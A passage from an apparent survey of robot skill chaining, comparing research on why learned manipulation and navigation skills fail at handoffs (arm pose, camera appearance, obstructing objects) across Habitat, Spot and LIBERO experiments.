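The distance *d* has a more basic limitation. It depends only on the robot's pose and joints, so a low value shows that the robot is in a familiar pose, but not that the next skill can succeed. The skills use camera images, but the steering does not compare them. If the cube has slipped to the edge of the palm while the fingers are in their usual positions, *d* can still be small, and the system hands over. In a kitchen, *d* would be the same whether a drawer was open or closed.

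### Skills interrupted before they finish

The methods so far wait for a skill to finish or reach a point the designer chose. A walking robot may need to switch skills at any moment, such as when a planner calls for a jump mid-stride. In *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues (2026) point out that switching at any moment removes the guarantee that skill chaining depends on. Nobody trained the interrupted skill to leave the robot in any particular state at that moment, so the next skill may have to start with one foot in the air and the robot's weight moving sideways.

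The usual solution is to bring the robot to rest between skills. This works if every skill can start from standing, but a robot that stops before a jump loses the speed that would have carried it further. Gigliotti and colleagues instead train a bridging policy that can use the robot's existing motion. They cut gaps in recordings of human movement and start the simulated robot at the beginning of a gap, with the momentum it would have there. They give the policy the state it has to reach, but not the recorded movement in between. Some gaps join two different recordings, so the policy also learns to connect movements that nobody performed in sequence.

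The training score covers both the state at the handover and what happens shortly afterwards, so it penalises a bridge that moves smoothly but leaves the robot about to fall. A single bridge serves all the frozen skills and does not need retraining when the team adds another.

They tested the bridge on three robots. A humanoid alternated between walking and jumping, although it had been trained to jump only from a standstill. Switching directly from walking to jumping failed, but the bridge moved the robot into a crouch from which it could jump without stopping. On a cart with a hinged pole, one skill swung the pole up and another balanced it, and the bridge found a moment when the balancing skill could take over. On a wheeled robot, the bridge slowed the robot before a tight turn that would otherwise have tipped it over.

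These results are videos without success rates, so they show that such handoffs are possible but not how often they work. The humanoid's crouch is also outside the set of states the jumping skill started from in training. Jumping from there lets the robot keep its speed, but tests of the jump in isolation are weak evidence of how well it works from that crouch. For now, the bridge chooses from a short list of entry states for each skill. The team wants it to learn which state to aim for, and argues that ordinary distance is a poor guide because two states can look similar but lead to very different outcomes.

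Some handoffs need no bridge. The same team trained a humanoid to kick a ball and then continue walking. The walking skill had already learned to recover from so many disturbances that it could take over after a kick without further training.

*RPG* (Xin, Bao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives every skill this kind of tolerance. Its humanoid has four fighting skills: jumping, punching, swinging a sword and kicking. At random moments, the training procedure cuts off the current skill and starts another from whatever state the robot is in. It also skips ahead in the reference movement at random. The team then freezes the skills and trains a network to blend their actions smoothly.

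The transition tests covered all 16 ordered pairs of skills, including each skill followed by itself, with 20 trials of each pair. Skills trained separately switched without a fall in 39% of trials on average, compared with 81% for the new method. The switch from jumping to kicking improved most, from 5% to 75%. Separate tests showed no significant difference in how closely the skills followed their reference movements, so the added tolerance did not noticeably harm the skills. The transition tests do not separate the effect of the random interruptions from that of the blending network.

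This is clearer evidence than the videos, but it comes from a different remedy, in which Xin and colleagues had to train all the skills together. Adding a fifth skill would probably mean retraining the others, since they have never taken over from it. A bridge between frozen skills avoids this retraining.

### When a familiar state would undo finished work

A bridge can help only if there is a state in which the results of the earlier skills are still in place and the next skill can succeed. Yang and colleagues argue that transition policies assume such a state exists. In their example of the potato in the bowl, no such state exists if the next skill works only with an empty bowl.

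A learned bridge might do this. The proximity reward depends only on whether the next skill succeeds, and Byun and Perrault's reward depends only on how closely the movements resemble the next skill's. Neither penalizes undoing earlier work, so a transition policy that tipped out the potato could earn a high reward under either method, even though the whole task would fail. This could not happen in the picking-up task, where each box disappears once the arm has picked it up. In a household task, the designer would have to add a check that the earlier results still hold.

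Byun and Perrault note that the same difficulty can arise when a later placement depends on the robot's grip. If the first skill produced the wrong grip, a bridge would have to put the object down and grasp it again. This amounts to repeating the first skill, so changing that skill would be simpler.

AtomBridge and SkillWeave are less likely to undo earlier work because they aim only for a suitable robot pose. For the same reason, they cannot help if the robot is already in the right pose and the policy fails because of something else in the scene, such as a potato in the bowl.

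## Household rearrangement: navigation that stops in the wrong place

A robot that tidies a home has to navigate between most of its other skills, and the next skill has to start from wherever the robot stops. If it stops half a metre too far from the counter, a skill that moves only the arm may be unable to reach the object, even if that skill did well in its own tests. Several teams have tried quite different remedies for this problem on the same family of simulated household tasks.

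### The hand-off problem in Habitat 2.0

*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) introduced a fast simulator of furnished apartments and three tasks for a wheeled robot with one arm. In TidyHouse, the robot moves five objects to where they belong. In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts another in. In SetTable, it fetches a bowl from a closed drawer and a piece of fruit from a closed fridge, and closes both afterwards. An object counts as placed if it ends within 15 cm of its goal. Grasping is simplified so that any object within 15 cm of the gripper can snap into place and never slips out.

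The team first tried a flat policy, a single network trained by reinforcement learning to do a whole task. This kind of network learned individual skills well, picking up the right object in 91.7% of tests in familiar conditions. But despite prolonged effort, the team could not find a reward that taught it to do the skills in sequence.

Training the skills separately worked much better. A planner with perfect knowledge of the task chose the order of the skills, and learned skills did the navigating, picking, placing, opening and closing. The team compared this with classical planning, which used the same planner and learned navigation but computed each arm movement from an obstacle map built from depth images. They did not test classical planning on SetTable because opening an unfamiliar drawer or fridge this way was an unsolved problem.

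Whether classical planning or learned skills did better depended partly on where the robot stood. On TidyHouse, classical planning did better when an ideal navigation skill always took the robot to a suitable place. With learned navigation, the learned skills did better, because a badly placed robot could not see enough of its workspace to plan properly. In PrepareGroceries, the learned skills did better with either kind of navigation because the cramped fridge made planning difficult.

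Success fell from stage to stage. Even with ideal navigation, fewer TidyHouse runs completed each successive pick and place, and learned navigation lowered success further. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022), Gu, Chaplot and colleagues later described the original success rates on the full tasks as nearly zero.

Szot and colleagues called the difficulty the "hand-off problem", meaning that one skill does not set up the next for success. The robot may navigate to a bad location, open a drawer only partway, or knock an object it will need later out of reach. Only the first is a failure to stop in the right place, since the others concern the state of the room.

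Under the training setup in *Habitat 2.0*, a robot could navigate successfully and still be badly placed for the next skill. Navigation counted as successful if the robot stopped within 30 cm of its goal and within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of the right direction. But the drawer-opening skill trained from a strip of floor only 15 cm deep and 75 cm wide, with about 10 cm of random variation added. A robot that stopped 30 cm too far back would pass the navigation test but stand outside the starting positions used to train the drawer-opening skill.

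Navigation was also harder here than in ordinary navigation tests, which give the robot a reachable point on the floor. The robot instead received the coordinates of the object, which might be inside a fridge, and had to work out where to stand and when to stop. In one training run, making the policy learn when to stop lowered its success rate by 20%.

The arm's pose was a smaller concern than the position of the base, because each skill had to re-home the arm before it finished.

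### Moving the base while the arm works

Gu and colleagues redesigned the subtasks so that a handoff could succeed from more positions. Their method, M3, lets the robot's base move while the robot picks, places, and opens or closes drawers. If navigation stops too far from a drawer, the drawer skill can drive the robot closer before reaching for the handle. In one example, the robot stopped between two drawers. It opened the wrong one when its base was fixed, but opened the one containing the bowl when its base could move.

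A mobile base enlarges the initiation set because a fixed-base robot cannot open a drawer beyond the reach of its arm, however much it is trained. For drawer opening, the training region grew from 0.15 by 0.7 metres to 1.2 by 1.2 metres, nearly fourteen times the area. For picking, the fixed-base skill started near the closest free position to the object, while the mobile skill started at any free position within 2 metres.

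The other change was to the navigation reward. The older reward used a single floor position as the goal, although several positions might suit the next skill equally well. A robot that approached a table from the left could lose reward because the training procedure had arbitrarily chosen a position on the right. The robot's observations did not indicate which position was the goal, so the reward was ambiguous and encouraged the robot to memorise particular rooms.

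M3 instead measures the distance to the nearest position in a whole region of acceptable starts. Let *d*(*x*, *g*) be the length of the shortest free path from position *x* to goal *g*, and let *G* be the region. The distance is then

*D*(*x*) = min over *g* in *G* of *d*(*x*, *g*),

and each step earns the decrease in *D*. As with the proximity reward for transition policies, the total depends only on where the robot starts and stops, so every stopping place in the region earns the same progress reward from a given start. The full reward also includes a bonus for stopping in the region while facing the target, a small cost for each step, and a penalty for collisions.

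The region consists of the same candidate positions that the manipulation skills start from in training. This design aligns the states where navigation ends with the validated start states of the next skill, without training either skill on the other's results.

### What the ablations separate

The team tested each version on new object arrangements in familiar layouts, and on an apartment layout that it had kept out of training. The figures are average success rates over the three full tasks:

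| Version | Familiar layouts | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for the whole task | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Fixed base, single navigation goal | 57.4% | 31.1% |
| The same, with fixed-base skills trained from the wider region | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| Fixed base, single goal, collision penalty | 65.2% | 44.6% |
| Moving base, single goal | 64.9% | 36.2% |
| Moving base, single goal, collision penalty | 67.9% | 49.2% |
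| M3: moving base, goal region, collision penalty | 71.2% | 55.0% |

Compared with the fixed-base version, M3 gained 13.8 percentage points in familiar layouts and 23.9 in the new one. Much of this came from the collision penalty, which raised success by 7.8 and 13.5 points when added to the fixed-base version. Letting the base move then added 2.7 and 4.6 points, and replacing the single goal with a region added another 3.3 and 5.8. The shares would differ if the changes came in another order, since without the penalty a moving base added 7.5 and 5.1 points. Still, more than half the improvement in the new layout came from teaching the robot to avoid collisions. A collision may make the next skill impossible to complete even if the robot stops in the right place. Gu and colleagues give the example of a robot that accidentally closes the fridge before it has put an object inside.

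Simply training a fixed-base skill from more starting positions lowered success. On TidyHouse, the success rate of picking fell from 95% to 45%. Part of that drop may have come from harder tests, because the wider starting region included positions from which the arm could not reach the object. But success on the full tasks fell too, so training from those positions also appears to have interfered with learning.

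Mobile skills have limits as well. The team trained them from different maximum distances around the target:

| Training starts for the mobile skills | Familiar layouts | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1.5 m | 69.5% | 52.1% |
| Within 2 m (M3) | 71.2% | 55.0% |
| Within 2.5 m | 67.4% | 49.7% |
| Within 4 m | 55.2% | 38.9% |
| Within 2 m, facing any direction | 67.5% | 46.4% |

A picking skill that starts 4 metres away has to do much of the navigation itself, and does it poorly. The starting region must be large enough to include the places where navigation may stop, but making it too large makes the skill less reliable everywhere. Results at 1.5 and 2 metres differ only slightly, so the exact optimum is uncertain.

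These gains are also only part of the rise from nearly zero in 2021, most of which came from changes other than redesigning the handoffs. Gu and colleagues' own fixed-base version, which follows the 2021 design, completed 57.4% of tasks in familiar layouts. It had better rewards and training, and the simulator's developers had repaired furniture layouts that made some tasks impossible. The team also made SetTable easier by asking the robot to put the fruit on the table instead of in the bowl.

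Unlike the retraining methods used for furniture assembly, redesigning a subtask does not train a skill on the end states of one particular predecessor, so an engineer can in principle reuse the skill in another order. In practice, the team still trained separate versions of the skills for each task, partly because the robot received an object's *original* coordinates. Opening a drawer moved the object inside away from those coordinates, so the picking skill started with the wrong target position.

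### Rules for when a skill stops

In the tests, M3 used simple hand-written rules to end each skill:

| Skill | When it stops |
|---|---|
| Navigate | The policy chooses to stop |
| Pick | The gripper holds an object and is within 15 cm of its resting position |
| Place | The gripper is empty and within 15 cm of its resting position |
| Open or close | The gripper has moved at least 30 cm from its resting position and returned to within 15 cm of it |

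Each manipulation skill could also run for at most 200 steps, and navigation for at most 500. The system kept the gripper from letting go during a pick or grasping again after a release. After every skill, it re-homed the whole arm.

These rules are practical because they need only the robot's own sensors, but a failed skill can satisfy them. An arm that reaches for a drawer, misses the handle and comes back meets the rule for opening. A placing skill can drop an object on the floor and stop normally, and even a correctly placed object may roll off the table afterwards. The next skill starts regardless, and M3 never repeats the earlier one. The rules also don't test whether the next skill can start. Later work on BEHAVIOR-1K adds that check for navigation by VLA skills.

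### Choosing again at every step

Yokoyama, Clegg and colleagues (2023), in *ASC* (Adaptive Skill Coordination), tested a different remedy on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Spot had to find small objects, pick them up and put them where they belonged. The team trained its navigation, picking and placing skills in simulation. The robot had the approximate location of each table or counter, but no map of obstacles or exact object positions.

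Plain sequencing runs navigation, picking, navigation and placing in that fixed order. ASC freezes the same skills and adds two learned policies:

- The coordination policy decides at every step which skills to use. It can run navigation together with picking or placing, because one moves the base and the other moves the arm. It can also return to navigation if picking is not working.
- The corrective policy controls the base or the arm whenever no selected skill does. It learns from the full task, including states that the separate skills never met in training.

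If *a*ᵢ is the action proposed by skill *i*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 when the coordination policy selects that skill and 0 otherwise, the robot's action is

Σ *z*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + *a*_corr,

where *a*_corr is zero for any part of the robot that a selected skill already controls. The handoff is no longer a single irreversible moment, since the robot can start to reach while still driving and can drive again after it has begun to reach.

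The team tested ASC in a furnished apartment and a cramped laboratory, with 30 objects in each, and ran 1,500 further episodes in simulation:

| Method | Apartment | Laboratory | Real total | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequencing | 23 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 44 of 60 | 87.8% |
| Sequencing with a prebuilt map | 22 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 43 of 60 | not tested |
| Coordination only | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 54 of 60 | 92.3% |
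| Coordination and correction | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 59 of 60 | 94.9% |

On the real robot, coordination added ten successes and correction added another five. The gain from coordination is probably not due to chance. The gain from correction could be, judging by the real trials alone, but correction also produced a gain of 2.6 percentage points in simulation, which is large compared with its uncertainty.

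The corrective policy helped with a conflict between skills. The navigation skill had learned to avoid obstacles, including tables, so the robot sometimes stopped too far from a table to reach an object on it. This caused the remaining failures without the corrective policy. With it, the robot failed only once, when the manufacturer's grasping software did not pick up a toy car.

Yokoyama and colleagues replaced learned navigation with Boston Dynamics' own navigation system and gave it a detailed map, but the map produced no improvement, and the robot still failed mainly at handoffs. One likely explanation is that the target was only an approximate position for the whole table or counter, so the robot could reach it precisely and still be poorly placed for a particular object.

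Testing the skills separately did not reveal this problem. The navigation skill reached all nine of its goals, and the picking skill succeeded in all 18 attempts, including some on partly hidden objects. The samples are small and there was no comparable test of placing, but more than a quarter of runs failed when the same skills were chained.

Coordination also helped after disturbances absent from training. Spot sometimes lost its balance while picking, and its control software moved it away from the object. ASC switched navigation back on, and the robot returned to the object. With plain sequencing, the navigation step had already finished, so the robot kept trying to pick from the wrong place.

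The coordination policy was difficult to train from a whole-task reward alone, so the team first used DAgger to teach it to imitate plain sequencing, then improved it by reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, success in simulation was 5.6%. Fine-tuning the skills instead of adding a corrective policy reduced success to 43.9%, because the skills lost abilities they had already learned. A single policy with the same training procedure reached 35.8%. The fine-tuning used a sparse reward for the full task and did not train each skill separately on its handoff states, so its result is not evidence against retraining in general.

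The tasks were narrower than those in Habitat 2.0. The robot handled small objects on open surfaces, with no drawers or fridge doors to open. A larger library of skills would give the coordination policy more to learn.

### One policy instead of separate skills

*Skill Transformer* (2023) argues for putting all the skills in one network. At every step, one part predicts which skill the robot should use and another predicts an action for that skill, both from the last 30 observations. The robot can therefore change skills at any time, without a separate planner or a termination rule for each skill.

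The network learns by imitating demonstrations of the whole task, including the movements between skills. On easy tasks in new scenes, it succeeded in 37% of episodes after training on complete demonstrations. It succeeded in 27.8% after training only on pieces of the task (navigating then picking, and navigating then placing), which left out the transition from picking to navigating again. Complete demonstrations therefore helped but were not essential.

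The main test asked the robot to move one object. In easy episodes, nothing was closed. In hard episodes, either the object or its goal was inside a closed container, and in very hard ones both were. The robot had to discover this for itself. The table gives success rates in new scenes:

| Method | All episodes | Easy | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 with a fixed order of skills | 13.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
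| M3 given the correct order | 22.6% | 58.7% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| Separate imitation-learned skills, correct order | 5.0% | 15.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Skill Transformer | 19.2% | 37.0% | 15.8% | 8.0% |

Skill Transformer's advantage over M3 with a fixed order is weak evidence about handoffs. The fixed order had no step for opening a container, so M3 had almost no chance in the hard episodes. With the correct order, M3 did better than Skill Transformer overall and much better on easy episodes, but Skill Transformer was slightly ahead on the harder ones.

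The comparison with separate imitation-learned skills is more informative, because they learned from the same demonstrations as the single network. Even when given the correct order, the separate skills succeeded in only 15.3% of easy episodes, compared with 37.0% for the single network. Sharing one network evidently helped, though some of the gain may come from its ability to retry a failed skill.

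The benefit of retrying is clearest in another test, in which the experimenters closed a drawer just after the robot had opened it. M3, given the correct order of skills, picked up the object in 24% of undisturbed episodes but only 0.5% of disturbed ones. Skill Transformer's success rate fell only from 26.75% to 19.5%. It had never trained with this disturbance, but it could choose to open the drawer again. M3 could not, so the result is more direct evidence for replanning than for using a single network. ASC, which kept its skills separate, could also return to an earlier one.

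The single policy also depended on the separate skills it was meant to replace, because M3, guided by a planner with access to the simulator's hidden information, produced the 10,000 demonstrations for the full task. The policy had already trained on 10,000 easy episodes. Engineers also can't replace one faulty skill in such a policy without retraining the others. Like M3, the policy received an object's original coordinates, which no longer identified the right object after a drawer had moved.

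### The same tasks with realistic grasping

Most of these simulated results relied on objects attaching automatically to the gripper. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) rebuilt the three Habitat tasks so that the robot has to grip objects by their actual shape, and added handles that it has to hold to open the fridge and drawers. The robot's skills could move its base, as in M3.

Realistic grasping lowered the isolated success rates. In the training apartments, the best picking skills for TidyHouse succeeded in 81.8% of tests and placing succeeded in 65.8%. The task needs five of each, so multiplying the rates gives

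(0.818 × 0.658)⁵ ≈ 4.5%.

The same calculation gives about 6% for PrepareGroceries and 19% for SetTable. M3 reached 71% on an easier version of the problem, and these skills would not come close to that even with perfect handoffs.

The team achieved these results partly by training a separate picking policy for each object. A cracker box fits in the gripper only along its shortest side. In TidyHouse tests, a policy trained on all objects picked up the box 29% of the time, compared with 72% for a policy trained on the box alone.

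Shukla and colleagues replaced navigation with teleporting the robot to its next position, with the same random variation in the base and arm as in training. The robot's pose therefore matched the validated start states at every such handoff. The placing skill also started from grips that the trained picking skill had produced, which resembles the use of stored successes in the cube-stacking experiment.

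The remaining losses are therefore useful evidence about objects. On TidyHouse and SetTable, the reinforcement-learned skills completed somewhat fewer chains than the product predicted. On PrepareGroceries, success dropped sharply when the robot reached into the fridge for the second time. The team attributes this to the first pick disturbing other objects on the crowded shelf. Even an ideal stopping position or a mobile base would not put those objects back.

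A different failure appeared in new apartments. Closing the fridge worked in 86.8% of tests in the training apartments but in none in the new ones, where the fridge door opened against a wall and the arm could not reach the handle. The opening skill still succeeded 88.1% of the time, so it regularly left the fridge in a state that the closing skill could not handle. The older simplified grasping had hidden this problem because it did not require the robot to get its gripper around the handle. Because closing the fridge never succeeded, composition efficiency is undefined for SetTable in these apartments.

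## Kitchen tasks: separating robot pose, appearance and moved objects

Three groups have used the LIBERO simulator to find out whether skills fail at handoffs because of the arm's pose, the camera images or objects in the way. They disagree about how much the images matter.

### Changes a skill should be able to ignore

BOSS tests skills against changes that their stated preconditions and effects do not mention. Yang and colleagues took 44 single-skill tasks from LIBERO and wrote a program that varies them by moving or adding an object, opening or closing a drawer, or putting one object inside another, provided that the skill's preconditions still hold. Each variation represents a scene that an earlier skill might have left behind.

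The team tested OpenVLA and three smaller behaviour-cloning policies. All four saw the scene only through a camera fixed in the room.

| | BC-ResNet-RNN | BC-ResNet-T | BC-ViT-T | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with lower success after one change | 68% | 66% | 50% | 66% |
| Average relative drop on those tasks | 67% | 35% | 34% | 54% |
| Success on all tasks, no change | 43% | 83% | 84% | 81% |
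| Success with one change | 25% | 67% | 74% | 54% |
| Success with two changes | 25% | 55% | 53% | 46% |
| Success with three changes | 23% | 49% | 56% | 35% |

The top two rows can overstate the harm. A task counts as harmed even if success falls only from 100% to 97%, so random variation alone would put some tasks in this group. The average drop also leaves out tasks that improved after the change, including two on which OpenVLA's success rose from 65% to 100%. The averages over all 44 tasks avoid both problems and still show clear harm. One change cut OpenVLA's success by a third and BC-ViT-T's by about an eighth.

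Adding more changes usually reduced performance further. The exceptions may be due to chance, because the sets with one, two and three changes contained different random changes. When the team added changes to the same scene one at a time, performance fell further with each one for all three smaller policies. The team found no sign that harder skills are affected more than easy ones.

BOSS also includes ten chains of three skills, with the arm returned to its home pose after each skill. Most chains' success rates were still far below the product of their skills' isolated success rates, so a good arm pose was not enough for these policies.

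### Why 57,000 demonstrations did not help

Training the policies on more varied scenes gave mixed results. Yang and colleagues generated 1,727 changed versions of the 44 tasks, replayed the original demonstrations in them, and kept the replays that succeeded. This gave them 57,000 demonstrations, compared with 2,000 originally. Training on the larger set raised success on the changed tasks from 25% to 31% for BC-ResNet-RNN and left it at 54% for OpenVLA. Success fell from 67% to 54% for BC-ResNet-T and from 74% to 64% for BC-ViT-T.

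One reason may be how the team built the dataset. Every new demonstration repeats an old movement exactly, so a policy can learn from it to ignore an irrelevant object, but not to steer around an obstacle. If an open drawer blocked the movement, the replay failed and the team discarded it.

This may have happened often. Each task has about 45 original demonstrations on average, so replaying them all in every changed version would take roughly 78,000 attempts. If the team did that, about a quarter of the replays failed. Some of these failures may have had causes other than obstruction, since a recorded movement can fail on replay even in an unchanged scene.

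Obstruction can't be the whole explanation, though, because two of the policies got worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that some policies struggled to learn from such varied images.

### Replaying 640 handoffs

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with a stronger policy, the frozen π0.5. They chose 64 ordered pairs of tasks from LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks in one kitchen, so that the two goals in each pair involved different objects or parts. For each pair, they saved ten states in which the earlier skill had just finished. They then ran the next skill from each of these 640 states under several conditions, using the same random numbers in the policy each time. "Leftovers" are the objects and drawers that the earlier skill moved.

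| Condition | Next skill succeeds | Arm hits a leftover |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in isolation | 98.0% | not applicable |
| Chained directly | 14.2% | not given |
| Arm re-homed | 82.8% | 17.8% |
| Arm re-homed, leftovers hidden from the cameras | 84.5% | 17.0% |
| Arm re-homed, leftovers physically restored | 92.8% | 2.0% |

Direct chaining lost 83.8 percentage points, and re-homing recovered 68.6 of them, so the arm's pose was by far the largest cause of failure. Hiding the leftovers added only 1.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.9) and may have had no effect. Physically restoring them added 10.0 points. The last 5.2 points remain unexplained, though some of that loss may occur because re-homing does not return the arm to exactly its usual pose.

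Most of the 10 points probably come from two drawers. After re-homing, 110 of the 640 runs failed. The next skill succeeded in 92% of the 500 states where the leftover was a loose object, failing about 40 times. The other 70 failures must have occurred in the 140 states with an open drawer. The arm also bumped into loose objects, but this seldom ruined a run, partly because the kitchen contains few of them. The result might be different on a crowded table.

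With the middle drawer open, five of the nine possible next skills succeeded in at most 4 of 10 runs, while three succeeded in at least 9. A rule that treats every open drawer as a problem would therefore interrupt some skills unnecessarily.

### How far re-homing helps other policies

In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three VLAs on 71 pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks. They changed the instruction once the earlier task was complete and left the arm where it was. π0.5 completed the next task in 25.1% of runs, GR00T N1.5 in 3.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, in 2.2%. All three succeeded nearly every time from the standard start states.

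Their measurements help explain why direct chaining fails so often. A skill still worked when they moved the gripper up to 30 mm from a demonstrated approach pose or tilted it by up to about 20 degrees. But turning the gripper 9 degrees about its own axis in one direction lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. When a task ended, the gripper was typically tilted 31 to 98 degrees away from the next task's demonstrations, depending on which task had just finished. Handoffs from tasks that ended with a larger tilt generally succeeded less often.

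Wang and colleagues also placed OpenVLA-OFT's arm directly at a good pose for the next task without changing the scene. The next task succeeded in 95.0% of runs when they did this early in the previous task, but in only 49.4% when they did it after that task was complete. Changes to the scene therefore seem to have lowered this policy's success rate by over 45 points, far more than the 10 points that π0.5 regained when Zhang and colleagues restored the leftovers. The task pairs and arm poses differed between the experiments, so the policies may be more alike than these figures suggest.

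Causeway uses a frozen VLA to move the arm back toward a pose from the next task's demonstrations. At each step, it calculates how to adjust the network's internal activations so that the resulting action brings the gripper closer to that pose. This raised success after a completed task to 63.4% for π0.5, 55.9% for OpenVLA-OFT and 32.0% for GR00T.

Re-homing recovered most of the loss for π0.5 in LIBERO, but it was much less effective in a different simulator. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 two-skill tasks, mostly picking up and arranging objects. Returning only the robot to its standard pose raised the later skill's chained success rate from 7.5% to 29.8%, and the whole task's success rate from 2.6% to 9.5%.

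### Which parts of the scene matter

Wagh and colleagues studied three-skill chains built from BOSS tasks, with a separate small policy for each skill. They focused on the ten of their twenty chains that succeeded in at most 30% of runs. In these, 88.5% of runs completed the first skill, 34.3% the first two and 7.6% all three. The second skill therefore succeeded in about 39% of the runs that reached it and the third in about 22%, while the skills averaged 79% in isolation. These figures overstate the typical loss because the team chose the worst chains. Across all twenty chains, 28.6% of runs succeeded.

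To find the cause, the team waited until a skill stalled, reset chosen parts of the scene to their usual state in the simulator, and let the skill continue.

| What the simulator restored | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Arm | 13.2% |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2% |
| Arm and secondary objects | 26.8% |
| Everything | 51.8% |

Secondary objects are those that earlier skills moved and the current skill doesn't handle. The object the current skill needs was usually still in place, with a median displacement of 1 cm.

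Resetting the arm made little difference here, but this does not contradict the 68.6 points that re-homing recovered for π0.5. Wagh and colleagues' system had already re-homed the arm at every handoff, so the arm-only test measures the value of re-homing it again after a stall.

Drawers and secondary objects mattered more in combination than separately. Restoring everything gave 51.8% success, but would have given about 35% if their effects had simply added up. A single skill may face both an open drawer and a misplaced bowl, so that fixing one doesn't help while the other remains. Alternatively, a drawer may cause the failure at one handoff and an object at the other.

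These resets show which parts of the scene matter, but not how they cause failures. For example, closing a drawer both clears the arm's path and makes the camera image familiar again.

### Appearance or obstruction?

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures in BOSS to changed images, while Zhang and colleagues attribute most failures that follow re-homing to collisions. Neither experiment fully isolates the proposed cause.

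The changes in BOSS affect physics as well as images. A skill's preconditions can hold while an added object stands in the arm's usual path. The results for individual tasks give some idea of which changes had which effect, since all the policies faced the same changed scenes. Three of the 44 tasks, numbered as in the BOSS results, show the contrast:

| Success before and after one change | BC-ResNet-RNN | BC-ResNet-T | BC-ViT-T | OpenVLA |
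|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 6 | 63% → 0% | 95% → 98% | 98% → 97% | 100% → 0% |
| Task 35 | 73% → 0% | 85% → 7% | 95% → 83% | 85% → 95% |
| Task 17 | 0% → 0% | 90% → 12% | 98% → 0% | 85% → 5% |

In task 6, the change ruined OpenVLA's performance but had no effect on BC-ResNet-T or BC-ViT-T, so it can't have made the task physically impossible. OpenVLA probably failed because the image was unfamiliar, although its arm may also have taken a slightly different path and hit an obstacle. Task 35 shows the same pattern with different policies. In task 17, every policy that could do the original task failed. Either a physical obstruction or an image that confused all of them could explain this.

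Comparing camera views gives better evidence that appearance matters. In *LiLo-VLA*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran BOSS's single-change test on policies with different camera views. The relative drop in success was 29.8% with a fixed room camera, 18.8% with room and wrist cameras, and 15.9% with a wrist camera alone. The changed objects were physically the same in each case, so much of the loss with the room camera probably came from what the policy saw. The remaining 15.9% could come from what the policy saw or from the objects' physical effects.

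The main system in that paper uses a motion planner to bring the arm close to each object without a collision, and covers irrelevant objects in the wrist-camera image with black rectangles. When the system was not trained on such masked images, its success on long tasks fell from 69% to 48%. So appearance can still matter after a planner has dealt with much of the obstruction.

Zhang and colleagues changed images and physics more cleanly, but their experiment lacks one useful condition. Physically restoring the leftovers also restores their appearance, so the 10-point gain doesn't isolate the physical effect. Subtracting the success rate with hidden leftovers (84.5%) from the rate with restored leftovers (92.8%) gives 8.3 points, a better estimate of that effect. It is still inexact because a hidden bowl disappears from the image, while a restored bowl appears in its usual place.

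Hiding an object also can't help if the arm is going to hit it anyway. In the drawer and plate example, the arm hit the drawer in all ten runs, whether or not the drawer was visible. An untested condition would keep the leftovers visible but let the arm pass through them. The success rate would then show how much their appearance matters once the path is clear. Collisions could have concealed an effect of appearance only in the roughly 17% of runs where the arm hit a leftover. For this policy in this kitchen, there is strong evidence that the leftovers obstruct the arm, particularly because collisions fell from 17.0% to 2.0% when the leftovers were restored instead of hidden.

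The best explanation for the disagreement is that the policies differ. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one feature of the LIBERO tasks at a time:

| Success rate | Normal | Changed lighting | Changed background | Changed arm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 6.6% |

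OpenVLA, which BOSS tested, almost stopped working when only the lighting changed. OpenVLA-OFT and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, handled new lighting and backgrounds fairly well, and π0 lost little when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects. All three models did badly when the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, which fits the large gain from re-homing. The team credits the wrist camera for much of the resistance to lighting changes. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without that camera still succeeded in 68.2% of runs with changed lighting, so its training must have helped too.

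The amount of training data matters too. In *StageCraft*, Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of VLA on 50 or 250 demonstrations of picking up a cup. With three extra objects on the table, the success rate fell from 78% to zero for the 50-demonstration policy and from 95% to about 85% for the 250-demonstration policy. Both policies faced the same objects, so obstruction alone does not explain why one failed every time. When a robot removed troublesome objects first, success rose to 66% and 98%, respectively. As in the other restoration experiments, this cleared the robot's path and the camera image at the same time.

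The collision is also partly a failure to use the camera image, which the term "obstruction" leaves out. The open drawer is visible in the image, but π0.5 repeats its usual movement, whereas a person would reach around the drawer. Demonstrations that steer around open drawers might correct this, but BOSS's replayed demonstrations could not include any.

### Measuring the space a skill needs

Zhang and colleagues use the policy's rigid behaviour to predict collisions. If a frozen skill makes nearly the same movement every time, an engineer can measure where the robot's arm goes and check that space for obstacles before running the skill.

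They divide the kitchen into cubes 1 cm wide and run the skill alone from its validated start states. For each successful run, they record every cube that the arm, the gripper or a held object passes through. The skill envelope is the share of successful runs in which this happens:

*E*ₖ(*x*) = (number of successful runs of skill *k* that pass through cube *x*) / *N*.

*N* ranged from 37 to 89 across skills. The method needs no failed runs and no tests of skill pairs, so ten skills need ten envelopes instead of ninety pairwise tests.

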